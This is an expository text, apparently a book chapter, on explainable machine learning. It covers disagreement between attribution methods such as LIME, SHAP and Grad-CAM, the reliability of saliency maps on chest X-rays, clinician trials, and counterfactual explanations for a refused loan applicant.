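Krishna and colleagues turned their interviewees' descriptions into six measures of agreement between two explanations. Four of them look only at the top k features, ranked by size regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement is the share that both include in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both include with the same sign.
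- Signed rank agreement is the share that match in both position and sign.

The other two measures apply to any set of features a user cares about. Rank correlation compares the two rankings as a whole and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Comparing the top two features in LIME's slopes for Ana (40, 20, 0) and her independent SHAP values (−20, +10, 0) gives perfect feature agreement and rank agreement. Sign agreement is only one half, because income has a positive slope and a negative SHAP value. Krishna and colleagues treated sign agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. Both results are nevertheless consistent with the same model behavior. The slope is positive because the score rises with income, and the SHAP value is negative because Ana's income is low.

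For their main experiment, they applied six attribution methods to models for four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models learned to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated each defendant high or low risk. Another, German Credit, described 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. The third contained news text and the fourth contained photographs. They used a pre-trained network for the photographs and trained the other models themselves. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler ones: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs.

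For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant, meaning they ranked features in roughly opposite orders. Some of those pairs may still have agreed for most defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, possibly because that dataset has more features and so allows more rankings. Disagreement was at least about as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

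In the news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. In the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with the same large regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The authors suggest that the size of the units, whether regions or pixels, may affect how much methods disagree, though the two comparisons also involved different methods.

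Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. On the COMPAS and credit data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but there was little agreement between the two pairs. The loan model shows the same pattern. For Ana, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give 40, 20 and 0, so income comes first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros both give 0, 20 and 0, because her income is recorded as 0, so savings come first. The methods disagree even though the model is very simple and none of them has made a mistake.

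### How people chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs, all for the neural network trained on the COMPAS data. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This percentage does not measure how common disagreement is in practice, because the researchers selected the examples. The paper's main text describes choosing examples with high disagreement, but an appendix contradicts this, describing the chosen examples as those with the highest rank correlation.

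When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness. Some participants said LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data.

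Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% who used ad hoc rules or were unsure is therefore 12 of 14 people. That sample is too small to generalize from, but the answers show that some experienced users lacked a sound way to choose.

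*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed adding agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objectives, so that developers could control how much the methods disagreed. This might reduce confusion for users, but two explanations can agree and still both be unfaithful to the model.

Sarpong and Commey argue instead that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the two methods have the same settings, and that otherwise it reflects the settings. They would first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, and then measure the sampling error. They would report a real disagreement only if all of these match. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have every property people reasonably want.

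Their survey appeared in 2026, but its literature search ended with 2024, apart from one later paper, so it reinterprets the older experiments and adds no new measurements of disagreement. Its interpretation fits the loan model well, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement in the 2022 study it explains, because that study compared methods that measure different quantities. Finding out would require giving the methods matching settings and measuring the remaining disagreement.

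### When LIME disagrees with itself

LIME can also give different results for the same input on two runs, because it usually draws its altered copies at random. This can happen when features interact. A linear surrogate fits the loan formula perfectly, so LIME gives the same result for it on every run as long as there is no penalty and the copies are varied enough.

Suppose another lender's score is 30 × income × savings, so only applicants with both get any points. Ana has savings but not a high income, so she scores 0. Suppose also that LIME fits its surrogate to only three applications on each run, Ana's and two altered copies. On the first run, one copy has a high income and scores 30, and the other has no savings and scores 0. The surrogate that fits all three has a slope of 30 for income and 0 for savings. On the second run, one copy has no savings, and the other has a high income but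 no savings. All three applications score 0, so both slopes are 0. LIME therefore attributes a large effect to income on the first run and no effect to either feature on the second, even though Ana's application and the scoring formula haven't changed.

Using more copies reduces this problem. Krishna and colleagues increased the number until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, which took 2,000 copies for the COMPAS and credit data and 500 for the news text. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the number of copies, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and an estimate of the variance. Reusing a seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate.

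Generating more copies doesn't determine how much weight the distant ones should get. If all four versions of Ana's application count equally, the slopes for this lender's score are 15 and 15. If each changed entry halves a copy's weight, the slopes are 20 and 10. Both results are stable, but they differ because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. MAPLE uses decision trees to weight real training examples instead of generating random copies. This bases the neighbourhood on patterns the trees have learned, but someone still has to choose what counts as near.

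### What a report should include

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements and failures of attribution methods to five choices. No method involves all of them.

| Choice | What it settles | Effect in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | District gets 0 in the independent version of SHAP and −10 in the conditional one |
| Reference (baseline) | What the score is compared with | Income gets −20 against the average applicant and 0 against Ben |
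| Path | The route from the baseline to the input | None, because the slopes are the same everywhere |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs the method tries, and how much each counts | LIME can separate income from district only if it tries impossible applications |
| Conservation rule | How a method that works backwards through a network's layers keeps the total constant | None, because the loan model has no layers |

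The last choice is the rule for dividing a network's output in methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods work backward layer by layer, dividing the output among each layer's units until they reach the inputs. The shares in each layer must add up to the same total, but different rules can give different results.

The survey turns these choices into a checklist of ten items. The first three define the question by specifying the model and exact output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. The next four describe the method, covering its value function or perturbation distribution, its path or sampling plan, the mathematical conditions it meets, and the approximation it uses, including the number of samples and the seed. The last three report evidence on whether scrambling the model or its training labels changes the explanation, how the explanation performs on at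 least one test of faithfulness and one of stability, and which known problems may apply.

The checklist would keep a reader from mistaking one quantity for another, but it doesn't help with choosing a baseline or value function. For Ana, a short version could be: "SHAP values for the score, compared with all applicants, with missing entries filled in independently, computed exactly from all eight sets: income −20, savings +10, district 0." Someone who had got −10 for district would then know where to look for the cause of the difference.

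### Dividing the score or the decision

The first item on the checklist matters especially for loans, because LIME and SHAP usually divide up a score, while applicants care about the decision. Ana's savings get +10, even though savings never change this lender's decision about anyone.

The same fact could mislead Ben. His SHAP values in the independent version are −20 for income, −10 for savings and 0 for district, which add up to −30, the difference between his score and the average. He might reasonably decide to build up some savings and apply again, but he would then score 40, like Ana, and the lender would refuse him again.

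One can apply SHAP to the decision instead, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Half of all applicants are approved, so SHAP divides −0.5 among Ana's features. The independent version assigns all of it to income and 0 to savings and district. This explains her refusal better, but it doesn't show how close she came to approval. Ben gets the same values, although he is 20 points further from approval.

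## Grad-CAM heat maps on chest X-rays

LIME and SHAP give each field of a loan application a number. A chest X-ray has pixels instead of fields, so researchers usually display its feature attributions as a heat map, also called a saliency map, with the most important regions in red. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used methods for making these maps.

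A heat map is evidence only about which region of an X-ray the model's score was based on, and how good that evidence is depends on the method and the network. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and the heat map is red over the lower left lung. This is evidence that the score was based on that region. A doctor would need other evidence to conclude that a particular property of the region counted, such as the cloudy patch that pneumonia can cause, or that the score had a medically sound basis.

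### From feature maps to a heat map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer because its patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects, while its grid still preserves their rough positions. The method has six steps:

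1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose an output, such as the pneumonia score, and calculate its gradient: how much the score would rise for a small increase in each cell of each map.
3. Average the gradient over all the cells of a map. This gives each map a single weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
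5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

As a formula, with k standing for any one of the maps:

heat map = positive part of (sum over k of average gradient of map k × map k)

The heat map depends on which of the model's outputs is chosen. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM highlights the dog for the dog score and the cat for the cat score. Several older methods produced nearly the same picture for both scores.

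The fifth step removes all evidence against the chosen output. Doing the same to Ana's SHAP values would remove the −20 for income and leave only the +10 for savings, which would not explain why she was refused. Selvaraju and colleagues suggested reversing the sign of the gradient to show the regions that count against an output, but a standard Grad-CAM map leaves those regions out.

Software also usually rescales the map so that its strongest cell is 1, which hides how strong the evidence was. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, until a network gave a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and almost zero to both animals. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them correctly. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a heat map for pneumonia can be vivid even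 when the pneumonia score is close to zero.

### When Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place

The averaging in the third step can make Grad-CAM highlight a location that had no effect on the score. For example, a network might have a single 2 × 2 feature map with 2 at the top left, 4 at the bottom right and 0 in the other two cells. If the score is twice the top-left value, it is 4, and the bottom-right value has no effect on it.

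The gradient is 2 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, which averages to 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 0.5, so the irrelevant cell ends up with twice the value of the top-left cell, which produced the entire score.

| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other two cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

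The last column shows HiResCAM, an alternative proposed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) to fix the problem. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies the gradient and the map cell by cell. Here it gives 4 and 0, exactly matching how the network calculated its score.

Suppose a second network doubles the bottom-right cell instead of the top-left one. Its average gradient is also 0.5, so its Grad-CAM map is identical to the first network's, even though the networks use opposite corners. For the second network, HiResCAM would give 0 in the top-left cell and 8 in the bottom-right.

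The fault cannot arise in networks that average each feature map and calculate the score from those averages in a single fully connected layer (one that forms a weighted sum of all its inputs). Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. If the score in the example were twice the average of the map, each cell's gradient would be 0.5, and both methods would correctly give 1 and 2. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, three common families of image network, as having this structure. For these, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map when applied to the last convolutional layer.

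If a network ends in one fully connected layer without the averaging, HiResCAM still shows exactly which cells raised the score, but Grad-CAM may not. If it ends in several fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does, neither method is guaranteed to show this. Many of the original Grad-CAM results used VGG-16.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on chest CT scans, using the same network and scan for both methods. In their examples of lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it look as though the network had relied on the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a model that was using the right organ.

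Even HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, not to pixels of the X-ray. In a deep network, a cell can depend on a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers when the heat map is enlarged to fit the X-ray. The colours therefore show only roughly where the evidence was, even when the arithmetic is exact.

### Randomising the model's weights

A heat map might trace the outlines in the image without reflecting the model, and a viewer might find it convincing because people look at those outlines too. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and checked whether the heat maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no connection between image and label to learn. If a method explains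 what a network has learned, its maps in both cases should differ from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

According to Draelos and Carin, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and gradient times input failed tests because they still produced convincing pictures for networks that had been randomised or trained on random labels, while Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. Draelos and Carin link the failure of gradient times input to its last step, which multiplies the gradient by the image and so carries the image's outlines into the explanation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, which sharpens the picture but also brings in Guided Backpropagation's weakness.

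The test can rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's maps are right. Grad-CAM passes, yet it gives the same map for the two small networks above. Randomising either network's weights would usually change the average gradient, and so the values in the map, but this wouldn't show that the original map had highlighted the wrong cell.

Selvaraju and colleagues had tested faithfulness differently, by comparing heat maps for 2,510 photographs with the results of occlusion. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these results was 0.254, higher than that of three older methods (0.168 to 0.220) but still low. A partly covered photograph is unlike the training data, so some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion test rather than from Grad-CAM.

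Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that someone can deliberately manipulate attribution maps into almost any shape while barely changing the model's prediction. This matters most when the person supplying the heat map has an interest in how the model appears.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps highlight the same places that radiologists do. They trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to recognise ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and medical devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images. The researchers compared these outlines with heat maps from seven methods and, as a human benchmark, with outlines by three other radiologists.

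The study measured overlap and hits. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. A hit means the hottest point of the heat map falls inside the radiologists' outline. The main comparison used only images where the network had correctly recognised the finding, to avoid penalising the heat maps for its wrong predictions.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best of the combinations tested, but still worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its hit rate was 29.4% lower than theirs, and its overlap was 24.0% lower in the published version (26.6% in the preprint). The gap varied widely between findings, with overlap 76.2% lower for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Heat maps did worst on findings that were small, long and thin, or irregular in shape.

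The network recognised medical devices very well, giving an X-ray with a device a higher score than one without in about 97% of random pairs. But the hottest point of the map landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is part of the reason the maps locate findings poorly in general, because software stretches a 14 × 14 grid over an X-ray that is usually about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell then covers a square about 143 pixels across, which is far too coarse to trace a thin tube.

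The network might also have recognised devices from something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues point out that overlap can be poor because the model uses the wrong evidence, because the heat map misrepresents the evidence the model uses, or both. Their experiment cannot show which of these happened. The averaging fault probably isn't responsible, because the usual DenseNet structure rules it out.

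Draelos and Carin go further and argue against judging an explanation by its overlap with an object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful heat map will highlight the tracks and overlap poorly with the train. Their results support this argument. On one network for everyday photographs, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the objects than HiResCAM's did (31.8% versus 29.1% on average), although only HiResCAM was guaranteed to show what that network used. Crowd workers who compared the two also tended to find Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object.

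This is a strong argument against using outlines to measure faithfulness, but Saporta and colleagues' comparison is still useful. They note that many large vendors of X-ray software use heat maps like these to show clinicians where a disease is. Overlap with the outlines is the right measure for that purpose, and the heat maps did badly on it.

Researchers still often ask clinicians whether heat maps look right. In the recent study *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray model and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They judged that 93% of the maps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review could not show what the maps look like when the model is wrong. The ratings also measure how plausible the maps look to clinicians, not how faithfully they show what the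 model relied on.

### From a location to a medical reason

Even a perfectly faithful heat map doesn't show which feature of a highlighted region affected the network's output. Red over the lower left lung could mean that the network responded to a cloudy patch, the texture of the image or a wire lying across the chest. Concept methods such as TCAV address this more directly.

Even knowing which property of the image the model used would not show whether its reason was medically sound. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest. A model that learned to recognise the drain would do well on X-rays of treated patients but might miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The drain lies in or near the affected lung, so the model's heat map could still look reasonable.

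Shortcuts like this are common, and they caused serious trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined the kind of network that many groups were then training to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In the public data, X-rays of infected and uninfected patients often came from different sources. The networks were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters radiographers add to mark left and right. These markings differ between hospitals, so they can reveal where an image came from.

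The maps alone did not prove that the letter markers affected the networks' outputs. The researchers also swapped the markers between images and observed the outputs, which tests for that effect directly. To call the markers a shortcut, they also needed to know, from outside the networks, how the data had been collected and that a letter on the film has nothing to do with a virus.

### Clinicians with a biased model

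Heat maps might protect doctors from a biased model if they can expose its bad reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 457 clinicians (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after hospital patients in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

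Six of the nine cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with image explanations. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from this baseline, in percentage points.

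| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The signs of bias in the explanations were easy to see. The heart failure model was biased against overweight patients, and Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that its explanation highlighted body fat. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example in which a model predicted pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The heat map clearly marked age-related features outside the lungs, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

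With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't see them (the figures in the table are rounded). The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't establish whether the explanations helped a little, did nothing or did slight harm. Even the top of the interval is well below the 11.3-point drop that the biased model caused. Healthcare Dive reported that the researchers saw clinicians' limited knowledge of AI as one possible reason the explanations didn't make up for that drop. Another may be that heat maps are so often blurry and slightly misplaced that readers learn to excuse a red patch in an odd position.

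The participants judged written cases and were not radiologists, so the result may not apply in every setting. More recent evidence is mixed and mostly weak. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but the study was only a survey.

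*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists reviewed 912 images, and with Grad-CAM their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the images without heat maps first, so some of the improvement in accuracy, and probably much of the drop in reading time, could come from seeing the same scan twice. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether a heat map helps a reader reject a wrong prediction, which was the main question in Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

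### Heat maps as a tool for finding errors

The best argument for heat maps is that developers can use them to find faults before a model reaches a clinic. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with photographs, training a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked their training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

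The heat maps showed only that the network used faces and hair. The researchers inferred from the pattern of mistakes that gender was the relevant property, and the count of training images explained how the network had learned it. The maps were useful because they suggested where to look, which they can do even if some of them are wrong.

Developers of X-ray models can do the same. In *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, researchers averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 randomly chosen chest X-rays to see whether their model relied on the edges of the images, where hospital markings tend to be. It generally focused on the lungs. An average like this would probably reveal a marker that the model relied on if it appeared in the same corner of every image. It could miss one that appeared in only a few images, and would not expose a shortcut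 inside the lungs, such as a chest drain. In *PulmoX-Net*, the clinicians noticed signs that 9% of the maps focused on artefacts, which are marks in the image unrelated to the patient's body. Those nine images may be more useful to a developer than the high average rating, because they are specific cases to investigate.

Heat outside the lungs can also be a false alarm, as with the CT scans where Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the heart. Saporta and colleagues call rejecting a good model because of a bad heat map their "nightmare scenario". A developer can guard against this by erasing what the map highlights, such as a letter in the corner, and running the model again. A large fall in the score would confirm that the model used the letter. If the score stays the same, either the map was misleading or the model had enough other evidence without the letter.

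## Counterfactual advice to a refused borrower

A counterfactual explanation is found by searching through many possible changes to the input for one that would have led to a different decision, whereas erasing a letter from an X-ray and running the model again tests a single change chosen in advance. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving these explanations to everyone who receives an automated decision, favourable or not, and the EU's Court of Justice has since used similar wording about varying a person's data. In one of their examples, a lender turns down someone with an annual income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. A statement like this can help a borrower understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without explaining how the model works internally.

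A high income is the only single change that would get Ana or Ben the loan. With it, Ana would score 80 and Ben would score 60, the lowest score the lender approves.

### Searching for the smallest change

Anyone can find these answers by hand, but a model with many inputs needs an automatic search. Wachter and colleagues look for a changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

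where x is the original input and f is the model. The first term is large when the new score is far from the target, and the second is large when the new input is far from the original. The search raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points, because a single run can settle on a poor answer, and the different answers can serve as alternatives.

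Suppose the lender sets the target at 60 and measures distance by counting changed entries. Ana's eight possible applications then compare as follows.

| Entries changed | Score | Squared gap from 60 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| income | 80 | 400 | 1 |
| savings | 20 | 1,600 | 1 |
| district | 40 | 400 | 1 |
| income, savings | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| income, district | 80 | 400 | 2 |
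| savings, district | 20 | 1,600 | 2 |
| all three | 60 | 0 | 3 |

When λ is above 1/200, an application with a high income and no savings has the best total. The resulting advice to Ana would be to earn more and get rid of her savings, because a score of 60 hits the target and 80 overshoots it. With a target of 80, the advice would be only to earn more.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) avoid this problem with DiCE, the method they present in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They point out that a counterfactual only has to be on the right side of the threshold, and that aiming for an exact value can cause unnecessarily large changes. DiCE therefore stops penalising an output once it is safely past the threshold. For a model that outputs probabilities and approves above 0.5, the penalty reaches zero at about 0.73. DiCE would still penalise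 a result like Ben's, which has no margin.

### How the distance measure changes the answer

The search also needs a way to compare changes in different features. Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are a student's race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average predicted grade. The table shows the answers for one student whose prediction was below average.

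| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (the student's real record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

GPAs normally go no higher than about 4, so the first answer is impossible. The search produced it because plain squared differences treat one GPA point and one LSAT point as equally large, although GPAs vary much less. Dividing each difference by the feature's spread corrects this. Squaring also penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so the search tends to alter everything slightly. Absolute differences remove that tendency, and the last answer leaves the GPA unchanged.

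Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure as a starting point. For the spread, they use the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the middle value. This works badly for yes-or-no entries. If 90% of applicants had savings, the deviation would be zero, and the measure would require dividing by zero. DiCE instead counts any change to a categorical entry as 1. Mothilal and colleagues admit that this does not reflect how hard a change is to make, and that a measure based on how common each category is would not either, since a new degree takes years however many people have one. They let users set their own weights.

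The search treated race as an ordinary number and at first gave the student in the table a race of −1. The researchers then ran the search once for each permitted value and kept the closer result. With the recommended distance measure, the counterfactuals for Black students combined a higher LSAT score with being white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but that did not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual gives only one change that would alter the outcome, and there may be others.

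### Sparse, plausible and diverse answers

A sparse counterfactual changes few entries, and a plausible one resembles a real case. For Ana, these aims conflict. The sparse counterfactual raises only her income and leaves her in district 0, where no one in this population has a high income. The plausible one also changes her district. Both applications score 80.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, which also separates the two versions of SHAP. The paper suggests checking any counterfactual by putting the original values back and seeing whether the decision reverts. Restoring Ana's low income brings back the refusal. Restoring her district makes no difference, whether or not her income is also restored, so the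 paper would call that change spurious. If the lender told her only that an applicant with a high income in district 1 would have got the loan, she could not tell which of the two changes had mattered.

Plausibility matters more for images. Wachter and colleagues note that researchers already had algorithms for finding the smallest change to a picture that alters a network's label. The altered picture often looks identical to the original, as when a network labelled an altered photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner". Such pictures seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so people can learn almost nothing from them about what distinguishes one class from another.

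A diverse set of counterfactuals gives people a choice of routes. DiCE generates several at once, minimising

average penalty for missing the decision + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity score is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². The score is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they differ in one entry, and about 0.89 if they differ in two, with each further difference adding less.

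If the lender approved anyone with 40 points, DiCE could return two separate routes for Ben, a high income or some savings. At the real threshold, Ana has no such alternatives. All four approved versions of her application include a high income, so a diverse set would only add unnecessary changes to her savings or district. Users can also specify which features DiCE may change, but if Ana ruled out a change of income, no counterfactual would exist.

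After DiCE generates counterfactuals, a separate step makes them sparser, so that they change fewer features. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, a 2026 paper, still uses DiCE as a standard baseline. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) found that DiCE almost always reached the desired decision but sometimes did so with an input unlike the real data. With a logistic regression model on a dataset of credit card defaults, DiCE succeeded every time, and the average distance to its counterfactuals was 35.28. FACE, a method that keeps to paths through existing data, had a distance of 5.61 but succeeded 54% of the time. The method the paper proposes always succeeded, at a distance of 7.23.

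### Necessary and sufficient reasons

"You would have been approved with a high income" may apply to Ana alone or to everyone. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties an explanation method might have and prove which combinations are possible. From this they sort such claims into five types of counterfactual, which take two forms. A necessary reason is something present in the input without which the decision would have been different. A sufficient reason is something that would have changed the decision if it had been present.

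The original lender's rule is too simple to distinguish the five types of reason, so the table adds a stricter lender that approves only applicants with both a high income and savings. For each type, the table shows the smallest reason for Ana's refusal.

| Type | What it asserts | Original lender | Stricter lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Everyone without this gets a different decision | low income | none |
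| Local necessary | Any change to exactly this part of her application changes her decision | low income | low income |
| Global sufficient | Everyone with this gets a different decision | high income | high income and savings |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Everyone with this gets a different decision, and all of it is new to her | high income | none |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Adding this to her application changes her decision | high income | high income |

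At the stricter lender, the last row is true of Ana only because she already has savings. The lender would refuse Ben even if he had a high income, so Ana's explanation would mislead him if she passed it on as general advice.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all existing counterfactual methods belong to the credulous family in the last row. DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues belong to it because both look for the closest input with a different decision, and they differ mainly in how they measure closeness. The main exceptions are two methods for giving global necessary reasons, which Amgoud and another colleague proposed in 2022. According to the paper, nobody had previously recognised the other three types.

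Credulous reasons are understandably popular, because one always exists if the model can produce more than one decision. The same is true of global sufficient reasons, but the other three types may not exist for a given input. For example, Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can identify part of the input in every case and also guarantee that changing that part will alter the decision.

They think people would often prefer necessary reasons where these exist, because a necessary reason is compact. They base this on earlier research showing that people like short explanations, and did not test it on users. If income had five bands and every band above the lowest led to approval, "your income is in the lowest band" would cover four sufficient reasons. This compactness can be a drawback for a borrower seeking advice, who may learn what to avoid but still want to know which band to aim for.

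All five definitions consider every possible application, including those that no real person could submit, so district does not appear in the table. If the definitions considered only real applicants, living in district 0 would count as a global necessary reason for refusal, because the original lender approves every real applicant from outside that district.

### Whether moving would help Ana

A counterfactual explanation describes a different application, while recourse is an action that a person can take. Ana cannot switch an entry from 0 to 1, but she might be able to move in with a relative in district 1. Whether this would help her depends on why income and district coincide.

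The table below compares two versions of the town. In the jobs world, anyone who lives in district 1 gets a well-paid job. In the rent world, people with high incomes settle there because they can afford it. A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It has an equation for how each variable's causes produce it, background variables for influences from outside the system, and a probability distribution over them.

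| | Jobs world | Rent world |
|---|---|---|
| District | background | = income |
| Income | = district | background |
| Savings | background | background |
| Score | 20 + 40 × income + 20 × savings | 20 + 40 × income + 20 × savings |
| Ana after moving | 80, approved | 40, refused |
| Ben after moving | 60, approved | 20, refused |

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Ana's move is usually written do(district = 1). In the jobs world, the equation for income still applies, so her income becomes high. In the rent world, the intervention removes the only equation that linked district to income, so her income stays low.

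The lender's formula is the same in both worlds, and its data are the same because each combination of income, savings and district describes the same share of people in each. Every attribution is therefore identical, including LIME's slopes and both versions of Ana's SHAP values. The counterfactual search also returns a high income in both worlds.

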